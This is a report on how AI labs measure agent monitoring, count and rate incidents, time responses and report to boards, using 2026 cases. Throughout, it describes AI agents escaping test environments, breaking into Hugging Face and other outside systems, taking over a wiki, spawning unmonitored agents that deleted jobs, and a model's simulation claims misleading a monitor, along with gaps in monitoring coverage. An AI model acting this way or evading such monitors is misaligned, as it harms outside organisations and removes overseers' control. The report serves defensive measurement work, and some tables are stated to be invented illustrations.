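A company that says it monitors its agents may mean that it records what they do, checks the records, has people review the alerts, or catches the bad events. The results below are invented and describe a company whose agents ran a million sessions in a month.

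| Share | Calculation | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logged | Sessions with a complete log ÷ all sessions | 950,000 of 1,000,000 (95%) |
| Activity analysed | Sessions that the monitor checked ÷ all sessions | 760,000 of 1,000,000 (76%) |
| Alerts reviewed | Alerts on which a person recorded a decision ÷ all alerts | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Bad events caught | Planted bad sessions that a person recognised ÷ all planted bad sessions | 24 of 40 (60%) |

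This company could truthfully report 95 per cent while missing two-fifths of the bad sessions. As with classifier coverage, the total number of sessions should come from the servers that run the models. The share of alerts reviewed is the easiest figure to improve without improving protection. A less sensitive monitor produces fewer alerts, so the same staff can review all of them.

A reviewed alert can also lead to the wrong decision. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network scanning in its research environment. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The June alert would count as reviewed, so a count of catches should include an alert only if the reviewer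 recognises the problem.

### OpenAI's 99.9 per cent

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how it monitors its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT‑5.4 Thinking that checked the agents' reasoning and actions within 30 minutes of the end of a session. The monitor covered more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic.

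In five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's red-teaming. No real session led to an alert at the highest level, which is for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

If there were 30 million sessions, the unchecked 0.1 per cent would be 30,000, or about 200 a day. The monitor raised a moderate alert in roughly one session in 30,000. If the unchecked sessions were like the rest, they would have produced about one such alert in five months. But these sessions came mainly from custom-built or local setups, which people may be more likely to use for unusual work, so they could have produced many more.

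The 30 minutes began when a session ended. If an agent did something harmful one hour into a ten-hour session, the monitor might not check it for another nine and a half hours. A better measure of delay would run from the harmful action until a person first looks at it.

OpenAI's more recent monitoring appears to be faster. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a good result, but it is one case, and a company should also report its slowest reviews.

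### What the denominator left out

The March figure of 99.9 per cent was a share of internal coding traffic. The July attack on Hugging Face came from cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to the technical report, monitoring had focused on coding rather than research workloads. The evaluations were therefore not counted in the total, so the March figure could have been accurate while nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the attack.

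An outside exercise gives some idea of how much else the March figure left out. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that about 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from internal agents running on GPT‑5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) specifies that this estimate covers traffic through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and is very uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2 per cent.

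The Codex figure is fairly close to OpenAI's own, but the share of API traffic outside monitoring was 6 to 25 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent in the March announcement. The share that no monitor analysed may be even higher, because traffic can be eligible for monitoring without being analysed.

After the attack, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. According to the technical report, OpenAI eventually aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Business Today reports that by late October, OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal Codex use.

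This would close the gap that mattered in July. The outside exercise can't confirm it because it covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI could make its claims easier to check by listing every environment where models use tools, with the number of sessions and the share analysed in each. A list from early July would have shown that no sessions from these cybersecurity evaluations were analysed.

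### Agreement with staff reports

OpenAI also said in March that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is weak evidence that the monitor misses little, because employees tend to report the most conspicuous cases, which are also the easiest to flag.

Suppose there are 200 bad sessions, 40 of them conspicuous and 160 subtle. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor flags all 40 conspicuous sessions and 16 of the subtle ones. It has caught every session the employees reported, but only 56 of the 200 bad sessions, or 28 per cent.

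Employees also can't report what an agent does overnight, when nobody is watching, and a dishonest employee won't report an agent that he told to misbehave. Even if the 20 reports were a random sample of bad sessions, the miss rate could still be as high as 15 per cent under the 3/n rule.

OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet measure with confidence how much its monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real use in several respects.

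### Planted tests

Nobody knows how many bad events are hidden in real traffic, so a company needs to add a known number of test events. Testers can stage harmless imitations of bad sessions, mix them in with ordinary work and count how many the reviewers recognise. The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are tests, but a few other people should, so that they can call off the response before anyone shuts down a cluster.

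If testers hand a recorded session to the monitor, they learn how well it detects the recorded behaviour, but not whether the monitor runs where that behaviour would occur. To test both, they have to start the session in the environment they want to check, such as a research cluster or an evaluation. Such a test in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations would probably have exposed the missing monitoring before July.

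A catch rate from a small number of tests is imprecise. With 24 of 40 planted sessions caught, as in the table, the true rate could plausibly be from 43 to 75 per cent. The catch rate also applies only to the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. In its August report, the company also said it was adding tripwires (decoys that set off an alert when someone touches them) and automated probes that regularly check whether controls work.

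OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitoring better at finding the same types of behaviour, so the replay is good evidence that it would catch a repeat of the attack and much weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack.

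### Anthropic's samples and missing logs

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it analysed much of its internal traffic only by sampling. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the rates for two monitors that check activity after it happens, though some of the categories overlap.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning by agents in common agent software | Output only | 100% |
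| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a large potential impact, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic through the programming interface with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling takes little work and can show roughly how common a problem is, but it is likely to miss any particular case. A sample of 0.2 per cent of 10 million exchanges contains 20,000. If none is bad, the 3/n rule puts the rate below 0.015 per cent, which still allows 1,500 bad exchanges in total. The monitor would miss any single one of them 499 times out of 500. It is more likely to catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If there were 200 bad exchanges, each sampled independently, it would pick up at least one about a third of the time.

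According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all involved traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in its earlier work on monitoring. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended this after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", but did not give a percentage.

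Some activity was not logged at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other unmonitored agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete its own and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record. The company says new controls would very likely prevent a repeat, though its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

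### Central records and staff privacy

Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by 1 January 2027. It plans to use AI to search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and models. The goal, which it calls moving toward "eyes on everything", was still in its roadmap on 19 October 2026.

Central records would help because an attack may leave small traces in several places. An odd request to a coding agent, a small code change and a login at 3 a.m. might each look harmless until someone sees that they came from the same account. In February 2026 Anthropic listed its monitoring of Claude Code use, proposed code changes and security events separately. To know whether it has met the goal, the company needs a list of critical activities compiled independently of its existing logs.

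The records would also reveal a lot about employees. OpenAI's monitor already has access to the full conversation in standard coding sessions, where an engineer may have typed something personal or complained about a colleague. OpenAI argues that it limits the intrusion by showing people only the sessions that look problematic. That helps, but a manager might still use the stored logs to judge someone's work. If employees expect that, some will switch to tools the company doesn't log, and the share of activity logged will fall.

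A company could reassure staff by telling them how many people can open the raw logs, how often someone opened a session that had raised no alert, and how long it keeps the records.

### Too many alerts

More monitoring usually means more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 200,000 sessions a day, about the rate in the OpenAI example, and two of them are seriously bad. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions, reviewers get 200 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 34 hours to review, which is full-time work for at least four people. A reviewer tired from a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

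Companies filter alerts automatically before anyone reads them. At Anthropic, a second stage removes likely false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to review. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about 46 a week. A small team can review that many, but if a company counts only these cases when it calculates the share of alerts reviewed, the metric misses any real problems that the filter removed. Staff should also read a random sample of the discarded alerts.

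Anthropic had trouble with too many flags in a related area, its checks on model training environments. By spring 2026 it was finding problems faster than it could filter or fix them. It froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

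A company can estimate how often staff wrongly dismiss alerts by having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the original decision. If the second reviewer finds real problems in 4 of 100, and staff dismissed 1,000 alerts that quarter, they probably missed around 40 problems, even though the company could report that a person had reviewed every alert.

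## Incidents: what counts, how severe, and how fast the response

Once a reviewer decides that an alert is real, the company has to decide whether to call the event an incident, and that choice can greatly change the count. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

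All three figures could be accurate, because they count different things. Losing control of an agent doesn't always lead to a successful attack, and a security incident under investigation may turn out to be a false alarm. No court has tested California's claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

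### Incident, hazard and near miss

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI news into incidents, where an AI system has played a pivotal part in real harm, and hazards, where harm is plausible but hasn't happened. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an incident because users lost their data.

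The same monitor lists Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as a hazard. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* explains that no harm had occurred yet. But the entry also mentions that the risk report cites recent cyber incidents, and in those incidents Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations. The label describes the main subject of the news, a new internal model and its possible dangers. An AI system writes these labels, and the OECD warns that the monitor's entries don't represent its official views, so a company shouldn't use them to count its own incidents.

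A near miss is an event that could have caused harm and did not. The OECD's two categories have no separate place for it, but a security team needs one, because near misses show which protections are weak before anyone gets hurt. A company could use these definitions:

| Category | Illustrative test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Someone suffered harm, or an agent or person used someone else's system without permission | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
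| Near miss | An agent or person got past a control, or tried to, without either result | An agent tries to reach the internet from a closed test and fails |
| Hazard | Harm is plausible, but nothing has happened yet | A test environment has an open internet connection that no model has used |

A narrow definition of an incident can keep a case from the public. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said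 the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It would count as an incident under the definitions above, because the agents used someone else's website without permission.

Incident counts also depend on the unit used. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One incident consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so there were seven runs in total. All four incidents happened in tests built by one partner and involved the same type of misconfiguration. Anthropic could therefore report one cause, four incidents or seven runs. The number of incidents is a reasonable headline figure, but the number of causes is more useful to the people who have to fix them.

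### A severity scale

A count treats a spam post and a stolen database alike, so each incident also needs a severity rating. The scale below is illustrative.

| Level | Harm | Access gained | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None beyond the task | Nothing to undo |
| 1 | Nuisance or minor cost | A public site or service, used without permission | Undone within a day |
| 2 | Lost data, money or service | Another organisation's private data or systems | Undone in days or weeks, at real cost |
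| 3 | Injury, or disruption of essential services | Administrator control of another organisation's systems, or a copy of frontier weights | Permanent |

severity = highest of the three scores, and at least 1 if a control failed

Averaging the scores would make a theft of weights look moderate because nobody had been injured yet. The minimum of 1 gives a failed control a rating even when, by luck, it causes no damage.

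The attack on Hugging Face would be level 3. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster. Claude Mythos 5's incident would be level 2. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. That would be level 2 if the company had a backup, and level 3 if the records can't be recovered. The posts on DSEwiki would be level 1.

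Nuclear regulators have used a comparable scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, for decades. It has seven levels and rates events by their effects on people and the environment, the barriers around radioactive material, and the plant's layers of defence. An event that only weakens the defences can be rated as high as level 3. AI companies could also rate incidents that weaken controls without causing harm, because a test environment with only one working control left is less safe than it appears from its harm record.

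OpenAI is developing severity levels that depend on behaviour. Its planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another organisation's security. A failed attempt would score 0 on a scale of effects, but somebody should still investigate it immediately. A company therefore needs behavioural triggers to decide whom to alert and a severity rating to describe the event afterwards.

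Ratings can also change as investigators learn more. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later tested this by editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then running Mythos 5 again from the same point. The model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the incident a serious case of misalignment and regrets relying so heavily on the model's own account. A company should keep the original rating next to the revised one so that readers can see how often its early assessments were too mild.

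### Seven clocks

"Response time" can refer to several intervals, so each needs a written definition of its start and end. The table applies seven of these definitions to the Hugging Face incident, using UTC times from OpenAI's technical report.

| Clock stops at | Definition | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first unauthorized act | 11 July, 04:38: a production server discloses secrets |
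| Detection | The company first notices something wrong | 19 July, 12:03 |
| Attribution | The company learns who or what did it | 20 July |
| Containment | The activity can't continue | 19 to 29 July, depending on the definition |
| Notice to the victim | The company tells whoever it affected | 20 July |
| Notice to authorities | The company tells a regulator or the police | Unknown |
| Publication | The company tells the public | 21 July |

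Detection took eight days and seven hours by this measure. The figure depends on which event counts as the start. Agents had reached the internet from the rebuilt test environment just after midnight on 8 July, which makes it eleven and a half days. Other OpenAI agents first got online through the same software, Artifactory, on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. (Artifactory is a service that OpenAI used to supply agents with software packages without giving them internet access.)

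The word "detection" also overstates what happened in this case. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI connected the agents to Hugging Face only when responders found stolen credentials among their files and Hugging Face recognised the credentials. If those agents had not triggered the alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what had happened.

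Perhaps an eighth clock should measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI says an internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders handling an outage on 5 July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A clock that stops when any employee notices a problem would make OpenAI look fast in May, even though the agents kept working for weeks.

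Containment is hard to define because responders rarely stop everything at once. OpenAI began to stop the active tests about five and a half hours after the alert. It reported that all workloads for that family of internal models were shut down by 23 July, then found one more checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company that counted only the first step would report containment in hours instead of ten days. The 29 July date is better because the remaining checkpoint could have resumed the attack.

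A later case shows why detection and containment should be timed separately. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring quickly flagged a model in training that had reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. In August, OpenAI had said that staff who receive an urgent alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the allegation is correct and the alert was urgent, the response missed that target by about an hour and a half. A good metric would be the share of urgent alerts for which staff confirm a false alarm or pause the activity within 30 minutes, reported with the slowest response time.

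OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, introduced in September, sets separate targets for publication. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The lack of a deadline is reasonable because a complex case may involve other organisations and take months to understand, but the company could meet every publication target while its worst cases stay secret. To avoid this, it could publish a short notice by a fixed date and add the explanation later.

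### Why averages mislead

Suppose ten incidents begin in a quarter. The company detects six of them after two days each and reports an average detection time of two days, unaware of the other four. If it finds those four 200 days after they began, the average rises to about 81 days ((6 × 2 + 4 × 200) / 10), but the median is still two days.

The median hides the four slow cases even after the company has found them, and slow cases are often the worst because an intruder has longer to work. An average leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so it looks best when detection is poor. If the company never found the other four, it would keep reporting an average of two days.

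A company should report the longest response time beside the median and list every serious incident that exceeded a set time limit. It should also group incidents by the quarter in which they began and update earlier quarters when it finds more. Planted tests give a rough idea of how many incidents remain undetected.

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the incident because it left out a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. Detection took about seven months, and any average detection time published in July would have excluded the incident.

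Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests, because finding four out of four known incidents is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53 per cent. The miss rate could be even higher, since that figure assumes the four incidents were independent and they had the same cause.

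### The agent incidents of 2026

The table brings together the main agent incidents of the year. "Unknown" means that no reliable date was found.

| Case | Start | Who noticed first | First public account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) attacks outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over DSEwiki | Spring, exact date unknown | OpenAI staff knew; how they learned is unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers | SiliconANGLE, The Business Times |
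| Three other Claude models attack outside systems | Unknown | Anthropic, in a search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents reach an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (unconfirmed) | Unknown | Unknown; government told 10 September (unconfirmed) | No source found for the dates |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol deletes users' files | Unknown | Unknown | By 12 July | OECD |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July (ended 13 July) | Hugging Face | 16 July, by Hugging Face | OpenAI |
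| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission in a UK government test | Unknown | UK AI Security Institute, apparently | 4 August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents enter RubyGems, a software repository | Unknown | Outsiders reported it before OpenAI acknowledged it | Unknown | The Business Times |
| OpenAI model in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | September | IBTimes UK |
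| Meta's AI systems enter systems they should not have | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | NPR |

The list is incomplete. CNA's early August article *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) also mentions unauthorized actions by GPT‑5.6 Sol in a security evaluation. Many of OpenAI's cases appear to remain private, given the difference between 27 and more than 80.

If the dates for the Medicare portal are right, 84 days passed between the access and the notice to the Australian government. California's complaint refers to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and IBTimes UK mentions Australian government websites, but neither confirms the dates.

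Accounts differ on who noticed the Hugging Face attack first. According to California's complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert on 19 July led the company to contact Hugging Face the next day. On either account, Hugging Face had detected an intrusion and disclosed it publicly four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

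Only the case of 20 September clearly began with an alarm from the company's routine monitoring. Anthropic found its own incidents, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A useful metric is the share of incidents that routine monitoring finds before a victim, a journalist or an outside researcher does. Companies should separately list incidents found through searches like Anthropic's, because a search that depends on a competitor's disclosure may come months late.

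### Legal deadlines

Some incidents also start a legal clock. The deadlines below are for the initial report.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from such an incident | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Reportable safety incident | 72 hours |
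| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies that have signed the EU Code must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code's rule on weights covers both theft by a person and a model copying itself out of the company's systems, and it applies even if nobody is injured.

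California's definition is much narrower. Theft of weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Someone could therefore steal a complete copy of a company's best model, and the company would have no duty to report it under SB 53 until somebody got hurt. The attack on Hugging Face may not have met the definition either. The top of California's complaint names the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws as legal grounds.

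These reporting periods generally start when the company learns of an event, not when it happens. Under a 15-day rule, a company that takes seven months to discover an incident and reports it two weeks later is on time. Meeting the deadline is therefore almost no evidence of how quickly a company detects incidents, so it should also report how much time has passed since the incident began. It also needs a record of who knew what and when, because an employee's observation in May might start the reporting period even if senior managers don't hear about it until July.

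### Whether the fix worked

OpenAI's repairs in early July show how a fix can fail. After agents caused an outage in Artifactory, the company rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service then failed. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again. A few days later they used a previously unknown flaw to take over the service.

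Retesting only the original attack would have made the repair look successful. A better test gives an attacker the same goal, here internet access, and allows any route. Three metrics would help a company learn whether it has dealt with the causes of its incidents.

| Metric | Calculation | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat causes | Incidents with a cause the company already knew about ÷ all incidents | 3 of 12 |
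| Verified fixes | Fixes that independent testers tried and failed to get around ÷ fixes marked complete | 14 of 20 |
| Isolation checks | Offline test runs checked for internet access just before they began ÷ all test runs meant to be offline | 9,400 of 10,000 |

The number of repeat causes depends on how broadly the company defines a cause. If an agent escapes through a new flaw in Artifactory, the cause is new if the company defines it as that flaw, but a repeat if the company defines it as agents being able to reach a shared service with a path to the internet. The broader definition is usually better, because a company can patch one flaw after another without fixing the design. Anthropic's four incidents had the same cause, but they did not show that a fix had failed, because the company had discovered none of them at the time.

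The third metric comes from Anthropic's response to its incidents. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic wants these tests to run without internet access by default, and wants the tester to verify this before every evaluation. A script could check this by trying to reach several outside addresses and refusing to start the model if any responds. This would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, because the internet connection was open, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which created their own route to the internet.

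To guard against that kind of escape, Anthropic asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. A monitor should also watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. Every prompt has to state that scope as an instruction. The prompts in all four incidents failed to name the systems in scope and wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

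Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's investigation found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test behind the Hugging Face attack, had never been solved by any model. These were 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard. The share of tasks with a confirmed solution would still be an easy metric to collect, and unsolvable tasks seem to drive agents to look for a way out.

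When Anthropic tested its safeguards on these incidents, new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation misled it. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is an improvement, but the failure rate is still too high to rely on the models instead of closing the internet connection.

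### When a higher count is good news

Suppose a company has 20 incidents in one quarter and notices 30 per cent of them. It reports 6. In the next quarter it has 16 and notices 75 per cent, so it reports 12. The count has doubled although there were fewer incidents. To correct for this, a company can use the catch rate from planted tests:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ share of planted incidents caught

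The estimate is rough because real incidents may be harder to detect than planted ones. But a manager or regulator who looks only at the count would penalize the company for the quarter when its security improved.

A rising count can also reflect a real increase in incidents. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. To separate a real increase from better detection, a company can search its old logs with its newest tools and assign each incident to the month it happened. By this method, Anthropic's fourth incident counts toward January. If the same search finds more incidents per million sessions in recent months than in earlier ones, the agents or their environments have probably become more dangerous.

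## Reporting to boards, regulators and the public

A director who sees only the number of incidents may punish a company for getting better at finding them. A security team should therefore tailor each report to its readers and the decisions they have to make.

The board decides whether to accept a risk, pay to reduce it or replace the managers in charge of it. It needs a few figures, each with a target and an agreed response if the company misses it. A regulator decides whether to inspect the company and whether it has obeyed the law, so it needs raw counts, definitions, dates and the underlying records. Members of the public decide whether to buy from the company, invest in it, work there or vote for stricter laws. They need figures that they can compare between companies and that someone independent has checked.

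Boards often get figures they can't use. *A Tool to Help Boards Measure Cyber Resilience* describes a survey of technical and organisational indicators and concludes that such figures, including the results of phishing exercises, don't help directors do their job. *Board-Level Cybersecurity Metrics* (Williamson, Higgins and Sanna, 2026) suggests that directors ask about threats, possible financial losses, the state of the company's defences, its suppliers and its business decisions.

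Practitioners disagree about which security metrics matter most to boards. In CSO Online's *Boards don’t need cyber metrics — they need risk signals* (2026), Mike Hamilton of Pisces International says that "the board only cares about money", while Richard Bejtlich of the security firm Corelight prefers the time taken to detect and contain an intrusion. Financial loss is a poor measure for a frontier developer, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company and never appear in its accounts. Response times are useful for incidents but don't show whether a model passed its tests, so a board needs a mixture of metrics.

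### A one-page report for the board

The table shows what the example company's board might receive. All the figures are invented.

| Metric | Target | Now | Last quarter | Trigger and action | Owner | Confidence in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates: decisions with complete evidence | 100%, apart from exceptions | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Any missed: withdraw the new access | Head of evaluations | High |
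| Gates: agent hours on fully tested models | 95% | 55% | 88% | Below 90%: test the most-used model first | Head of evaluations | Medium |
| Gates: dangerous requests that pass the safeguards | Below 2% | 1.0% | 6.9% | Above 5%: restrict the model | Head of safeguards | Low |
| Weights: weakest tested route | SL3 | SL2 | SL2 | Below SL3: close the route within 7 days | Chief information security officer | Medium |
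| Weights: exit margin | Above 10 | 56 | 0.6 | Below 1: cut the limit on outgoing data | Head of network security | Medium |
| Weights: decryptions by people without a second approval | 0 | 12 of 200 | 9 of 180 | Any: investigate within a day | Chief information security officer | High |
| GPUs: missing chips | 0 | 200 | 150 | Above 100: treat as possible theft | Head of infrastructure | Medium |
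| GPUs: unattributed jobs that loaded a frontier model | 0 | 0 | 2 | Any: stop the job and investigate | Head of infrastructure | Low |
| GPUs: nodes with current firmware and valid attestation | 95% | 57% | 49% | Below 50%: replace old nodes sooner | Head of infrastructure | High |
| Incidents: planted bad sessions caught | 90% | 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 | Below 75%: add human reviewers | Head of monitoring | Medium |
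| Incidents: longest time to detection | 7 days | 200 days | 41 days | Above 30 days: commission an outside review | Head of incident response | Low |
| Incidents: urgent alerts cleared or paused within 30 minutes | 100% | 46 of 46 | 39 of 41 | Any late: review the case | Head of incident response | High |

The last column rates how reliable the data is, not how well the control works. The zero for unattributed jobs is rated low because the logs behind it may be incomplete. Time to detection is also rated low because an incident that nobody has found could be older than 200 days.

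Directors should be careful with the trends, because the rise in gate coverage from 16 to 17 decisions could be luck, and even the rise from 18 to 24 planted sessions isn't clearly more than chance. The fall in agent hours on fully tested models matters much more. Together, the first two rows show that the company tested slightly more of its models while its staff moved much of their work to one it hadn't tested.

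### A space for what nobody can count

Wendy Nather, a former chief information security officer, tells CSO Online that boards should hear about incidents, near misses and changed assumptions even when nobody can put a number on them. She warns that regular metrics can lull directors into a false sense of security. A few sentences under the table could cover such things:

- We assumed that our offline tests had no route to the internet. One did, and we are checking the others.
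- Two evaluators think that the next release date leaves too little time for the slowest tests.
- Our plan for protecting weights assumes that criminals can't find new software flaws cheaply. AI models may have made that assumption wrong.

Managers may tone down these notes before the board sees them, so the people who raise a concern should be able to write it themselves. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board receives each risk report with the internal criticism of it. The board also gets quarterly updates on staff complaints that the company has broken the policy, including complaints the company could not substantiate.

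### Why one overall score misleads

A director may ask for a single score, which can hide a complete failure in one area. If one company scores 75 out of 100 in each of the four areas, and another scores 100 for gates, GPUs and incidents but 0 for weights, both average 75, even though anyone could steal the second company's models. Counting weights double only lowers the second company's score to 60, which still looks like a company with moderate problems.

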